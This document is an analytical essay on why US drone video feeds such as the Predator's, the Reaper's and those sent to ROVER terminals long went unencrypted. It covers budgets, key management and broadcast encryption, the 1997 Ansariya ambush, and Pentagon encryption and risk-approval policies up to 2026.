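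Falling prices can make retrofitting cheaper than building encryption in. If the price of encryption equipment stays level for five years and then suddenly halves, the retrofit costs $60 million, which is $5 million less than building encryption in. But electronics usually get cheaper gradually, and an air force that builds encryption in also benefits from that because it buys most of its equipment after the first year. If the price falls steadily to half over the five years, it averages three quarters of the original, so building encryption in costs $50 million, while the retrofit still costs $60 million. With a steady decline, the price would have to fall by more than 83 percent before retrofitting became cheaper.

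Bellovin's conjecture about 1995 fits the case for waiting fairly well, since the first flyable video encryptors could have been very expensive and then dropped quickly in price. But these totals leave out the harm from five years of unencrypted video. In the example where waiting saves $5 million, waiting is better only if the enemy's access to the video causes less than $5 million in damage.

### The successor that never came

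Another good reason to postpone a retrofit is that the aircraft may soon be replaced. The Air Force hoped DarkStar would take over the Predator's missions, and Stephenson expected high-altitude drones like DarkStar to be capable of encryption. If DarkStar had replaced the Predator, money spent on encrypting the Predator would have been largely wasted.

In the invented example, suppose a successor might replace the whole system at the end of the fifth year, just before the retrofit. Waiting then costs nothing if the successor arrives and $90 million if it does not, while building in encryption costs $65 million either way. Waiting has the lower expected cost if the successor is more than about 28 percent likely to arrive. An official in the mid-1990s could honestly have believed that DarkStar's chances were better than that.

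The cancellation of DarkStar in 1999 removed the argument for waiting. ROVER did not yet exist and far fewer people depended on the open signal then, so this was probably the best moment to reconsider encryption, but there is no public record that anyone did. No official has publicly named DarkStar as a reason for the original delay, so its influence is an inference from the timing and from Stephenson's remark.

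The successor that did arrive, the Reaper, had the same gap. Boing Boing's *Hacking the Predator drone* reproduces a Journal passage in which people familiar with the matter said the Reaper's video could be intercepted in much the same way as the Predator's. The Air Force was then buying Reapers at $10 million to $12 million each, while Boing Boing put the price of a Predator at $4.5 million. General Atomics expected the Air Force to order as many as 375 Reapers. The Reaper was faster and better armed than the Predator, but buying it added to the Air Force's stock of unencrypted equipment.

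### What the Air Force planned and paid for

The budget documents for fiscal years 2012 to 2016 show how the retrofit went. A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, and the Air Force usually sends Congress its request the February before that. The two main projects in the requests were the VORTEX video transceiver and the Predator Primary Data Link, which upgraded communications between the aircraft and its control station.

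In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) for fiscal 2012, the U.S. Air Force repeated the promise to encrypt the Predator's data links. It requested only $206,000 for VORTEX that year because it expected to finish the development work cheaply. A year later, its *Exhibit R-2* (2012) for the Predator put the total cost at about twice the earlier figure and delayed completion by nine months. The Air Force gave no reason for the increase, although it had added testing to the plan.

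| Predator budget request | Total development cost of VORTEX | Planned end of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2012 | $5.4 million | April to June 2013 |
| Fiscal 2013 | $10.7 million | January to March 2014 |
| Fiscal 2014 | $10.2 million | January to March 2014 |

The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2* (2013), its fiscal 2014 request, contained no further money for VORTEX and dropped the sentence promising encryption. The Air Force had brought some of the spending forward into fiscal 2012 and 2013 and later reported the development as finished, so this was not a cancellation. It also cut planned fiscal 2014 spending on Predator development by $2.3 million because of "higher AF priorities", but the same amount reappeared as future spending on missile software, so the cut apparently did not affect encryption.

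Developing VORTEX for the Predator cost $10.2 million, a little more than the price of two Predators and 2.5 percent of the total the Air Force expected to spend on developing the aircraft. In fiscal 2012 alone, the same budget included $40 million for sensors on a different drone, the Predator C. Congress had added money for that aircraft, so the Air Force could not necessarily have spent it on encryption. Still, the development cost seems too small to explain a gap that had lasted since the 1990s.

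Installation could have cost far more than development, but the development budget does not break out VORTEX's share of the separate account that paid for all modifications to existing Predators. That account fell from $161 million in fiscal 2012 to a planned $9.7 million in fiscal 2014. By then the Air Force was winding the Predator down. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2* (2014) for the aircraft lists about $760,000 in remaining development money for fiscal 2014 and $1.4 million for fiscal 2015, with the last of it due in fiscal 2016.

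The cost of encryption is also hard to separate from that of the larger projects that included it. Developing the primary data link cost $26 million, but that also covered faster data transmission, internet-style networking and military-standard signals. The Air Force spent another $4 million in fiscal 2010 on a control-station retrofit that supported encryption among other things. It also awarded General Atomics a $26.8 million contract for data-link upgrades to control-station retrofit kits, according to AFCEA's *General Atomics to Support Predator Data Link Upgrades*. The VORTEX figure alone understates the cost of encryption, but adding up these projects would overstate it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this money the Air Force would have spent on better communications anyway.

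### The Reaper's moving date

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2* (2012) for the Reaper, engineers finished developing the aircraft's VORTEX link to troops in fiscal 2011. The Air Force then planned to spend the $21 million in its fiscal 2013 communications request on a new satellite capability and networking. But the VORTEX link still needed software and installation, and the Air Force tied much of that work to other work on the aircraft. In fiscal 2011, VORTEX shared a $38 million development budget line with high-definition sensors, landing gear and a laser altimeter.

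The U.S. Air Force originally expected interim software for the newer Reaper, Block 5, in September 2013. Two years after it set that date, its *Exhibit R-2* (2014) for the Reaper moved the software to fiscal 2016, a slip of at least two years. Work on a second phase of VORTEX would start in fiscal 2015, as part of a later software release. The next year's request, *Exhibit R-2* (2015), replaced the second phase with "Phase 1" and continued the work into fiscal 2016 under what the Air Force called a new hybrid strategy. The Air Force did not explain the change, but it may have settled for a simpler version to deliver something sooner.

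Funding for Reaper development was shrinking at the same time. *MQ-9 UAV*, the U.S. Air Force's fiscal 2014 budget request, projected spending of $194.6 million in fiscal 2015. The Air Force lowered that to $170.4 million because of higher priorities, and Congress then cut another $21.3 million to keep the program affordable. The final figure, $148.6 million, was almost a quarter below the original plan. Automatic federal budget cuts had already helped reduce the fiscal 2013 total. None of the documents connects a particular cut to VORTEX, and the late software had other causes too, so the cuts may have slowed encryption without being the main reason for its delay. Because the encrypted link was bundled into a larger software release, problems elsewhere in the program could delay it, and it was held up when that release ran late.

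In September 2016 the Air Force was still preparing to buy VORTEX retrofit kits and software for Block 5 Reapers, which may already have carried an earlier version of the equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Block 5 VORTEX Retrofit* (2016), a contracting notice, announced that General Atomics would receive the work without competition, because the government did not own full rights to the Reaper's technical data and no other firm had the knowledge to do it. Proprietary technology had also made it harder to add encryption to the Predator two decades earlier.

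## Was the need to share video a good reason to leave it unencrypted?

Some officials had a reason unrelated to cost for leaving the Predator's video unencrypted. They worried that encryption "would make it harder to quickly share time-sensitive data" within the US military and with allies, according to a Journal passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2009) in *17th December 2009*.

The worry deserves to be taken seriously because shared video saved lives. Shachtman quotes Lieutenant Colonel Greg Harbin as saying of the video, "I would be dead without this technology." Before troops had ROVER, people who could see a target had to describe it by radio to people who could not. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one such exchange during the war in Afghanistan "became a screaming match". On a later mission, a controller watching video from a B-1B bomber noticed that a colleague had read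 out the wrong coordinates for an airstrike.

### What encryption would have demanded of the troops

Much of the argument depends on which encryption the military had in mind. The NSA certifies Type 1 encryption equipment for classified information, and the equipment is subject to handling rules. In Schneier's account, with it the military would have had to classify and control both the Predators and the ground terminals, and every user would have needed a security clearance. Many of the soldiers who needed the video had none. In Fox Business' *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks*, David Kahn, whose company sold encryption software for military use, explains that the armed forces mostly treated information that quickly went stale as unclassified. Soldiers therefore needed no clearance to watch the video as long as it stayed unencrypted.

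One of Schneier's readers objected that people don't need a clearance to watch HBO, which is also encrypted. This is a fair objection, because the clearance requirement came from the rules for military equipment, not from encryption itself. Another reader, a former Army drone operator, thought the keys would have needed only the secret-level clearance already required for encrypted radio keys. But he agreed with Schneier that soldiers on the ground and foreign allies were a harder problem.

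Terminals near the fighting could also be captured, and Kahn says the military tried to limit encryption hardware in the field for this reason. A captured terminal gives the enemy the equipment to study as well as the keys inside it.

Two radios can agree on an encryption key by exchanging messages, but some receivers could not do this. A commenter who signed as Cerebus wrote that the military prohibited some ground stations from transmitting, so an aircraft had no way of knowing that they were watching. Cerebus gave no source, but the restriction is plausible because a radio transmission can reveal where troops are hiding.

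Finally, encryption would have required the military to distribute keys. An Air Force officer told Shachtman that the military could "absolutely" encrypt the video securely, but that there was "no way" every key would reach the lowest levels of the Army and Marine Corps. He also did not know whether commanders would trust their soldiers with keys.

### Schneier's choice between two options

Schneier concluded that leaving the video unencrypted was "almost certainly the right decision". He argued that keys would be hard to manage for so many kinds of viewers, that a missing key could stop a drone from moving quickly to a new area, and that allies and soldiers without clearances might never receive the video at all. He thought the danger of leaving it unencrypted was small, because insurgents who looked at random video without knowing its context would seldom learn anything they could use in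 time.

He was comparing open video with the encryption available from the NSA, which had designed it to withstand Soviet intelligence. He preferred a third option, a lighter commercial grade of encryption. Soldiers without clearances could hold its keys, read them out over an insecure phone line or keep them in a back pocket. He thought it would be imperfect but good enough against insurgents. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that he was not arguing against encryption, "only that it's not at all obvious" that the military should have used it.

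Schneier's argument is a reasonable defense of an officer who had to choose between Type 1 equipment and no encryption, but a much weaker defense of the institutions that left the officer with only those choices. By March 2009, a third option was close to being a product. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, Enerdyne demonstrated an upgrade for ROVER receivers that used AES-256, a public encryption standard. But Enerdyne did not explain how troops would get the keys, which was the difficult part.

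### Counting the keys

The problem involved about 600 aircraft and 8,000 receivers, based on counts that officials and Enerdyne gave in 2009.

One arrangement gives each pair of aircraft and receiver its own key, which takes 600 × 8,000 = 4.8 million keys. An aircraft could encrypt its video with a temporary key and send it once, then encrypt that small key separately for each receiver. If the enemy captured a receiver, every aircraft could stop sending it the temporary key, and nobody else would need new equipment or new keys. But each aircraft would have to store 8,000 keys, and adding one receiver would mean updating all 600 aircraft.

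The opposite arrangement is to give all 8,600 devices the same key. This is much easier to set up, but losing one receiver exposes the video from every aircraft until the military changes the key on all the other devices. Such a loss is almost inevitable in a fleet this large. If each of the 8,000 receivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being captured in a year, the chance that the enemy captures at least one that year is 99.97 percent.

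The military could limit the damage by changing the shared key every day, so that a captured key soon stopped working, but 8,000 receivers would then need a new key daily. If 1 percent of those deliveries failed, 80 receivers would show no picture that day, perhaps including one used by soldiers under fire. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* frames the choice as a comparison between lives lost to key management failures and lives lost to interception, though Bellovin did not claim to know which would be greater.

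### What pay television had already worked out

Nicholas Weaver, another commenter under Schneier's essay, replied that satellite television companies had solved this problem. They broadcast one signal to a huge number of homes, cannot guard the boxes that decrypt it, and must be able to cut off customers who stop paying. Each box therefore has its own keys, so a company can exclude lost or stolen boxes without sending new keys to all the others. A skeptical commenter, Clive Robinson, noted that pay television companies had almost never got their encryption right at the first attempt, or even the tenth. Their record suggests that the method might not have been quick to build, though even a flawed version would have kept out people who had only ordinary receiving equipment.

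Cryptographers call the general technique broadcast encryption. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes an efficient version. The scheme arranges receivers in a tree that joins them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on up to the whole fleet. It then defines many overlapping groups, each consisting of one branch of the tree minus a smaller branch inside it, and gives each group its own key. A receiver stores enough secret material to work out the key of every group it belongs to and no others.

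The sender encrypts each message once with a temporary key. The sender then chooses groups that together include every receiver except the lost ones, and encrypts the temporary key once for each group. If there are eight receivers and the enemy has captured numbers 3 and 6, two groups are enough: receivers 1 to 4 without number 3, and receivers 5 to 8 without number 6. Each of the six remaining receivers can recover the temporary key, but the enemy cannot, even by combining everything stored in the two captured receivers.

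Naor and colleagues proved that if *r* receivers out of *N* are lost, the sender needs at most 2*r* − 1 encrypted copies of the temporary key. Each receiver has to store ½(log₂ *N*)² + ½ log₂ *N* + 1 keys. The number of places in the tree must be a power of two, so 8,000 receivers fit into a tree with 8,192 places, and log₂ 8,192 is 13. Each receiver then stores 84.5 + 6.5 + 1 = 92 keys. If the enemy has captured 100 receivers, the sender transmits at most 199 encrypted copies, compared with 7,900 if it had to address each remaining receiver separately. At 16 bytes per copy, the 199 copies take up about 3 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a video signal.

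The scheme also suits receivers that must not transmit, because a receiver needs only its original keys and the current broadcast. Naor and colleagues designed it for devices that are not always connected and may have missed earlier messages. Users have to do almost nothing. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*, call it the most popular broadcast encryption scheme because the AACS standard for video discs uses it. People who watch those discs don't load keys or know that their players contain any.

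An air force would have needed to adapt the scheme, because a drone carrying the secrets for the whole tree would expose them all if it crashed in enemy territory. Staff at a base would have to prepare the encrypted copies before each flight and load only those and the temporary key onto the drone. The extra work would fall on a few hundred airfields and control stations rather than on troops at thousands of front-line positions.

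The scheme was published in 2001, too late for the Predator's designers to use. ROVER's developers, who began in 2002, could have used it, although they were in a hurry and turning a published proof into a rugged radio takes a lot of work. Once the military was buying thousands of terminals, the claim that nobody could manage the keys was no longer convincing.

### Receivers that nobody had listed

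Cerebus was not persuaded by the comparison with television. A satellite company has a list of its customers' boxes. Cerebus wrote that receivers the sender did not and could not know about were common in the improvised coalitions of the 2000s, and a sender cannot choose a key for such a receiver.

Another commenter, Brian, answered that if unknown receivers can pick up a signal, insurgents can watch it too. That is correct. An air force that insists on letting unlisted viewers watch its video also accepts that the enemy can watch. That may be right for a short time, for example when an allied unit arrives with its own receivers and is already in danger, but it is a poor basis for the permanent design of a fleet.

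Broadcast encryption can make the unlisted group smaller. Naor and colleagues suggest leaving places in the tree unassigned and treating them as excluded until someone needs them. With 8,192 places, this would add at most 13 exclusions to each message, however many places stayed empty. Officers could keep a stock of terminals already loaded with keys and give one to each new ally on arrival. But the terminal would have to reach the ally before it needed the video, and an ally using its own incompatible radios still couldn't receive the video.

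Undetected losses are a harder problem. A commenter called Swedge pointed out that soldiers may not learn for a long time that the enemy has captured, stolen or bought a terminal. The sender can exclude only receivers it knows are missing, so a lost terminal can decrypt every new temporary key until the loss is discovered. Units would have to account for their terminals regularly, as they do for weapons. Even so, an enemy with one stolen terminal is less dangerous than a signal that anyone can watch with ordinary equipment.

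### When the threat assumption expired

This effort was worthwhile only if someone was likely to watch the video without permission. Officials expected local opponents would not manage to, and that expectation could seem sensible in 1995. Bellovin recalls that Russia seemed friendly then, and China was not yet rising as fast as it later did.

A decision to leave video unencrypted can be right when officials make it and wrong later. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that encryption key failures would leave troops without video on 2 missions in 100, and that losing the video does five times as much harm as having an enemy watch it. Encryption would then do as much harm as enemy viewing on 10 missions in 100. An official who expects the enemy to watch 1 mission in 100 should leave the video unencrypted. If cheap equipment later lets the enemy watch 30 in 100, leaving the video unencrypted does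 three times as much harm as encrypting it would.

If better key management reduces failures to 1 mission in 200, encryption becomes worthwhile once the enemy watches more than 2.5 missions in 100. But losing the video also did more harm to US troops in 2009 than in 1996, which strengthens the case for sharing it even though interception had become easier. Shachtman reports that sending video to ROVER terminals became the top priority for most American air crews after General Stanley McChrystal issued strict new rules on airstrikes in Afghanistan.

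Schneier thought it possible that officials simply "forgot to update their Bosnia-era threat analysis". This is hard to reconcile with his verdict that they decided correctly. If nobody compared the risks again, the video was still unencrypted in 2009 because of a decision made in the 1990s, and it was partly luck that the decision still had merit. Bellovin was more critical of the delay, writing that by the time interception had become commonplace, the military could no longer upgrade quickly.

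Fox News reported that the Joint Staff officers who discussed the gap in 2004 and 2005 worried that Russia or China would doctor the video, so their talks did not change the old assumption about local opponents.

The need to share video was also a weak reason for not guarding against doctored video, because digital signatures would have authenticated it without encrypting it. The sender signs with a secret key, and viewers check the signature with a public key that even the enemy can safely have. Every ally could still have watched signed video, and a captured terminal would not have held the key needed to forge a signature. But signatures would have required digital video and new software, and many ROVER terminals still received analog signals in 2009. There is no public record that anyone proposed signing the video.

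A review date would have forced officials to recheck the original assumption. Suppose the Pentagon had written that assumption down in 1996 and promised to review it every three years. The first review would have been in 1999, the year the DarkStar replacement was canceled. The second would have been in 2002, the year of the British hobbyist's discovery and the first work on ROVER, and a year after Naor and colleagues published their scheme. By the third, in 2005, officials would have had the CIA report on interception in Baghdad.

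The review in 2002 would probably have mattered most, because the military had not yet bought its thousands of terminals. It could have required new ones to accept encrypted video, even while aircraft kept sending unencrypted video. Reviewers might still have decided to wait, just as senior officers in 2004 gave priority to roadside bombs. But they would have had to state that insurgents still could not watch the video, and someone could have asked for evidence.

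More evidence came soon afterward. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2010 that during the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli forces were surprised to find advanced intelligence-gathering equipment from Iran in the command centers of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. US officials believed that Iran was also backing militias in Iraq. Enerdyne, which wanted to sell a remedy, correctly stated in its March 2009 announcement that enemy combatants were intercepting analog drone video.

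### What an enemy can learn from hours of video

People who defended the open video usually imagined an insurgent watching it live. Kahn argued that even if insurgents saw a drone above their own position, they would have no time to respond before it fired. One officer told Shachtman that an insurgent would need to know where and when aircraft were flying, and dismissed the matter with "You have bigger fish to fry." Shachtman disagreed, reasoning that if live video helped American troops, it should help insurgents as well. That doesn't entirely follow, because video can be far more useful to soldiers who know what the aircraft is looking for.

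But an enemy can also record video and study it later. Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that recordings could reveal how drones search, which routes they fly home and how well their cameras see through camouflage. This information stays useful for more than a few minutes. The militants in Iraq had kept many hours of recordings and shared them between groups, which suggests they found some lasting use for the footage, even if only as propaganda.

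In the best documented case of harm from unencrypted drone video, fighters from Hezbollah and another Lebanese group, Amal, ambushed 16 Israeli naval commandos near the coastal town of Ansariya in September 1997. Eleven of the commandos died, as did a doctor who came to rescue them. According to Ynetnews' *What really went wrong in botched 1997 Shayetet 13 operation?*, Israeli drones had filmed the commandos' planned route on several flights in the preceding weeks and transmitted the video unencrypted.

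The Israeli military knew that the transmissions were unencrypted. It believed that the way it flew the drones kept an enemy from telling which mission the filming was for, and this had apparently worked for hundreds of missions. Schneier made much the same assumption when he wrote that video without context was of little use. At Ansariya, an enemy could infer the context from repetition, because the drones followed the coast, stopped at a possible landing site and scanned the route inland again and again.

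An Israeli commission concluded in 2010 that Hezbollah had intercepted the drones' live video and based its preparations for the ambush on it. One recording dated from four days before the ambush. Ynetnews infers that Hezbollah could have had more than five hours of footage. But the commission found that Hezbollah did not know the exact date of the raid and had probably kept the ambush in place for several nights.

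Earlier inquiries had disagreed. The first could not establish whether the video had leaked and attributed the ambush to chance. Two of the three members of a later commission believed that Hezbollah had acted on its own estimates without knowing the plan. The 2010 commission had better evidence because Hezbollah's leader had since shown the footage on television, and the commission could match it with the military's archive. This makes its conclusion the most credible of the four, but it came too late to count as a warning the Pentagon ignored.

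Israel had two encrypted drone systems in 1997, but it reserved them for special operations and did not classify the commando raid as one. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel used an unencrypted drone because it misjudged Hezbollah's technical ability. American officials made the same kind of error about militants in Iraq.

The need to share video was a much better reason to leave it unencrypted during combat than before a planned raid. When troops are already fighting, many people may need the picture at short notice, and the enemy has little time to use it. Leaving that video unencrypted was defensible while the only alternative was Type 1 equipment. Before a planned raid, a small, known group needs the pictures and the enemy may have days to study them, so sharing was a poor reason to leave them unencrypted, even in the 1990s.

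### Sharing encrypted video in 2026

Schneier predicted that the military would not encrypt its video by 2010 or 2014 unless the NSA relaxed its rules. He was too pessimistic about the technology but largely right about the timetable, because the Air Force almost certainly missed its 2014 date for the Reaper.

The concern about allies proved justified as the US military adopted encrypted terminals. According to Australian Defence Magazine, American forces ordered about 1,000 ROVER 5 terminals with Type 1 encryption, but the manufacturer offered foreign customers a separate model, the ROVER 5i, with AES-256. L3Harris (2026), which now makes ROVER terminals, acknowledges that its export models could not work with systems using the NSA's high-assurance channels. American and allied troops could therefore both have encryption and still be unable to watch the same video.

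L3Harris announced that the NSA had approved two of its terminals, the portable ROVER 6Sc and a handheld model, to close this gap (ASDNews, *L3Harris ROVER and TNR Products Receive NSA Approval for International Sales*, 7 January 2026). Allies can now buy an upgrade that lets them receive video alongside US troops who are using NSA encryption. L3Harris says that more than 50 nations are eligible and that this is the first time such an arrangement has been possible.

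The announcement came 16 years after the Journal's story, and approval seems to have taken longer than building the terminal. L3Harris' *ROVER 6Sc Transceiver* (2022), a product sheet from October 2022, already advertised encryption for international coalitions more than three years before the NSA's approval became public, though the company calls the approval process expedited. L3Harris' *ROVER 6S Transceiver* (2025) lists Type 1 encryption, AES and the ability to work with coalition encryption in a single terminal for US forces, so American troops don't need to carry a different radio for each group of partners.

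An ally that is allowed to buy a terminal may not have a working one in the field, and L3Harris does not report how many allies have ordered one. Each buyer needs approval from the State Department and must obtain the encryption component through a government-to-government sale. An ally that joins a campaign at short notice could arrive without a terminal that can show the video.

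## How do official rules let a known gap remain?

The Pentagon's standing rule on encrypting drone video, *Encryption of Imagery Transmitted by Airborne Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Control Communications*, dates from 27 July 2011, more than two and a half years after troops in Iraq captured the first laptop. The Pentagon marked the rule secret but later released it under the Freedom of Information Act.

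The instruction replaced two memoranda from 2009. The first, dated 7 April, concerned encrypting drones' wireless communications. The second, dated 6 August, a few weeks after the July laptop discoveries, concerned the cryptographic methods for doing so. The instruction gives their titles but not their terms, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2011 rule was new. But both titles refer only to unmanned aircraft, while the instruction also covers the crewed aircraft to which the open signal had spread.

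### What the 2011 instruction requires

The instruction sets three main requirements. Aircraft must encrypt the pictures and video they transmit by radio, drones must have encrypted control links, and armed drones must use NSA-certified Type 1 encryption for those links. A supporting provision addresses the ROVER problem by requiring ground terminals to be able to receive encrypted pictures.

For unclassified video, units may use a public encryption standard instead of NSA hardware. This is close to the lighter commercial option Schneier wanted, but the NSA supplies the keys, so someone still has to get them to the troops.

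The released text does not mention authentication. NSA-approved equipment may provide it anyway, but an official checking a control link against the text would ask only whether the link was encrypted.

Two of the instruction's four exceptions let units use a different kind of encryption. Older systems with other Type 1 equipment may keep it, and secondary links such as communications relays may use other methods. The other two exceptions let units go without encryption.

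One exemption covers drones that weigh less than 20 pounds and normally fly below 1,200 feet at less than 250 knots. They are exempt because of their limits on size, weight and power, until the Pentagon's chief information officer and its under secretary for acquisition find encryption "technically and fiscally feasible". The other lets combatant commanders, who run US military operations in a region or a field such as space, approve exceptions "to meet operational necessity".

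### An exemption with no end date

The small-drone exemption was reasonable in 2011. A drone that a soldier carries in a backpack has little battery power to spare, and the Air Force was still struggling to encrypt video from much larger aircraft. But the released text gives the exemption no end date, so it continues if the two officials never review whether encryption is feasible. The text sets no deadline for that review and no price at which encryption counts as affordable.

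The instruction does order the under secretary to develop "a roadmap and implementation timeline" for small drones, crewed surveillance aircraft and the camera pods that aircraft carry. It sets no due date for the roadmap, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon completed it. A finished roadmap would not have ended the exemption by itself, because ending it requires a finding from both officials. The Pentagon has since split the under secretary's post in two, so it is less clear whose finding would count.

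Crewed surveillance aircraft had no exemption, yet they too were to get a timeline for compliance. The Pentagon was ordering immediate compliance and planning for late compliance in the same document. The Predator and Reaper were not on the roadmap's list, and more than half of them still lacked full encryption in October 2012. Presumably either combatant commanders had approved exceptions for them or the Air Force was flying them in violation of the rule, but it is unclear which.

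The released text lets the combatant commander, the person under the most pressure to have working video immediately, decide when to make an exception. The commander may have a good reason, for example when troops under fire have only an old receiver. But the text does not define operational necessity, limit how long an exception lasts, or require the commander to report it to the chief information officer.

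The Department of Defense listed the instruction on a web page in September 2012 and still listed it in November 2025, with the same title and date and no sign of amendment or cancellation. It was therefore probably still in force more than 14 years after it took effect.

The small-drone exemption matters more now than in 2011. It covers control links as well as video, and it applies whether a small drone carries a camera or a warhead. In 2025 the defense secretary ordered cheap, expendable drones for every squad by the end of 2026, including types that attack by crashing into a target. An exemption for a limited class of aircraft can therefore come to cover many weapons without any change to its text.

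The technical argument for the exemption has also weakened. The PX4 autopilot can sign its messages in software, without added hardware. Keys are still hard to manage, but size and weight no longer explain why a small drone has neither encryption nor authentication.

### How an official accepts a risk

The 2011 instruction covers one kind of protection. Officials use a broader process to decide whether a military system may operate at all, and that process lets them lawfully field a system with a known gap. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), which replaced a rule from 2014. The Pentagon's chief information officer still listed it in an online library in July 2026. The framework is much too recent to explain how officials approved the Predator, but it shows how they could approve a system with a similar gap now.

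Suppose a program office wants to field a drone whose video downlink is unencrypted.

1. The system's owner rates the harm that would follow if the drone lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. An owner who believes that the video goes stale within minutes may give confidentiality a low rating, which reduces the protection the drone needs.
2. The owner selects protections from a standard list and adjusts them to fit the drone. A senior official called the authorizing official approves both the rating and the resulting security plan.
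3. An assessor tests the drone and writes a report, which should record that the video is unencrypted. If the risk is unacceptable, the owner also prepares a plan of action with milestones for fixing it.
4. The authorizing official reviews the security plan, the assessment report and the plan of action, then records a decision. The official can approve the drone, approve it with conditions, allow it only for testing, or refuse. If the risk is "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of that service must first record agreement or disagreement.
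5. After approval, the program manager oversees a review at least once a year. The authorizing official can withdraw the approval at any time.

A known gap can remain through each of these steps without anyone breaking a rule. If the authorizing official approves the drone at the fourth step, the official accepts the risk and the drone receives its authority to operate. The instruction does not state that a chief information officer's disagreement blocks the approval. It sets no limit on how long a gap may stay on a plan of action, although it refers to a separate rule on managing vulnerabilities.

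The process still has advantages over how the Pentagon handled the Predator's video. The authorizing official must be a government employee with training and relevant expertise, and cannot delegate the decision. The official's annual evaluation includes their management of cybersecurity risk. The file shows who knew about the gap and who accepted it. If the Joint Staff's discussions in 2004 and 2005 had produced such a file, the public account of them would not depend on two unnamed officers.

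### Who bears the harm

The official who accepts a security risk is usually not the person exposed to it. If insurgents see a drone's video and anticipate a raid, the harm falls on the troops carrying it out. Those troops have a representative in the authorization process, and the authorizing official must tell operators about the possible effects of any remaining risk. But when the Pentagon's senior risk committee accepts a risk on behalf of the whole department, under Department of Defense rules a receiving organization "may not refuse to deploy the system".

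To keep the decision close to the people who need the system, the instruction recommends choosing authorizing officials from the leaders of organizations that carry out the mission, and not only from information technology offices. This helps with weighing a system's benefits against its risks, but it doesn't change the fact that a delay is visible immediately, while an interception may come years later, when the official who signed has another job. The senior officers set aside the Joint Staff's concerns at least three years before troops found the first laptop.

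Officials can also be too cautious. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that advises the Pentagon, describes an urgent request from a military command in March 2017. Officials took 14 days to approve it and set the requirements. Procurement, development and testing took another 72 days. The security process for granting the system authority to operate then took more than 210 days, over 70 percent of the total. The institute attributes part of the problem to a presidential order that made agency heads more accountable for cybersecurity, which made approving officials more averse to risk.

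This is a single case, chosen to illustrate delay, and it does not show what the reviewers found during those seven months. They may have prevented a serious mistake. But the command had declared the need urgent, and troops presumably went without the system in the meantime. A process this slow gives commanders a strong reason to look for ways around it.

### Colonels get the authority

The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 10 July 2025, lets commanders at the level of an Army colonel or Navy captain grant authority to operate for small drones. These commanders may also buy, test and train with the drones, but may not delegate these powers further. The drones must stay in "closed loop" networks, separate from the Defense Department's.

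Hegseth argued mainly for speed, writing that "our major risk is risk-avoidance." He wrote that drones accounted for most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, that America's adversaries together made millions of cheap drones a year, and that US units lacked the small drones they needed. He argued that units should treat small drones as consumable because they resemble munitions more than expensive aircraft.

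The comparison with munitions is partly reasonable. Spending seven months approving a drone makes little sense if the unit will lose it within weeks or a better model will replace it within the year. Hegseth wanted the military to buy small batches and refresh them every few months. If approval took as long as it did in the 2017 case, each batch would be out of date before anyone could approve it.

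Moving the decision to colonels also brings it closer to the people who bear the harm. A colonel who approves a drone may command the soldiers who will fly it, and will have to explain any losses. But the memorandum does not require these commanders to have the training or technical expertise that the 2022 instruction requires of authorizing officials. It also proposes rating contracting officers and program executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness, none of which would reward an executive for delaying a drone to secure its control link.

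A colonel also sees only one unit's share of a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 colonels each buy 50 drones of the same model for $2,000 apiece. The model's control link lacks authentication, and there is a 20 percent chance that an enemy will use this gap to make all the drones useless. A fix costs $1 million to design and nothing to copy.

| Invented figures | One colonel | All 200 colonels |
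|---|---|---|
| Value of the drones | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Expected loss from the gap | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Cost of designing the fix | $1 million | $1 million |

No colonel acting alone would pay for the fix, and each could reasonably refuse, even though it is worth four times its cost to the whole force. The example counts only the value of the drones, so it understates the harm if soldiers depend on them in a fight.

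The memorandum partly addresses this problem with the Blue List, a central catalog of approved drones, software and components. Items on the list already have authority to operate, so one review can serve every unit that buys them. But colonels may also approve laboratory prototypes, commercial products and drones built by their own troops, if these comply with the law. People outside the unit may never check whether those drones share a flaw with others.

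Hegseth wrote that small drones should not have to meet older military "communications requirements that increase cost and decrease speed of delivery", but he did not mention encryption. It is unclear whether he meant to include the 2011 encryption rule, which is not among the documents he cited or canceled.

His memorandum covers drones of up to 55 pounds, but the 2011 exemption stops at 20. A 30-pound attack drone therefore seems to need Type 1 encryption on its control link under the 2011 rule, even though the 2025 policy holds that it should be cheap, replaceable and free of costly communications requirements. A commander could find support in the 2025 text for avoiding the expense, or in the 2011 text for requiring the protection.

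### The Army drops the approval

Six months later the Army went further and acknowledged, in a guidance memorandum dated 29 January 2026, that buying networked small drones quickly and in large numbers "will require the Army to assume more cybersecurity risk" (Department of the Army, 2026). The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, signed the memorandum, which the Army issued on 5 February, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

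Under the Army's guidance, a small drone needs no authority to operate if the drone, its controller and its viewing terminals all stay off the military's information network. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 instruction, which requires even stand-alone systems to have a valid authorization before they begin operating. The Army may have relied on Hegseth's order to change or delete service policies that overregulated small drones, but his memorandum let colonels grant authority to operate and did not remove the need for it.

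The Army kept several safeguards:

- A drone that connects to the network must first have both an authority to operate and a separate authority to connect.
- Drones with critical components from foreign suppliers that US law restricts may not connect to Army networks at all.
- Commanders must ensure the protection of data that small drones use, store or transmit.
- Anyone who wants an exception must apply to the chief information officer and explain the cost and the effect on the mission.
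- The guidance does not apply to small drones that collect intelligence.

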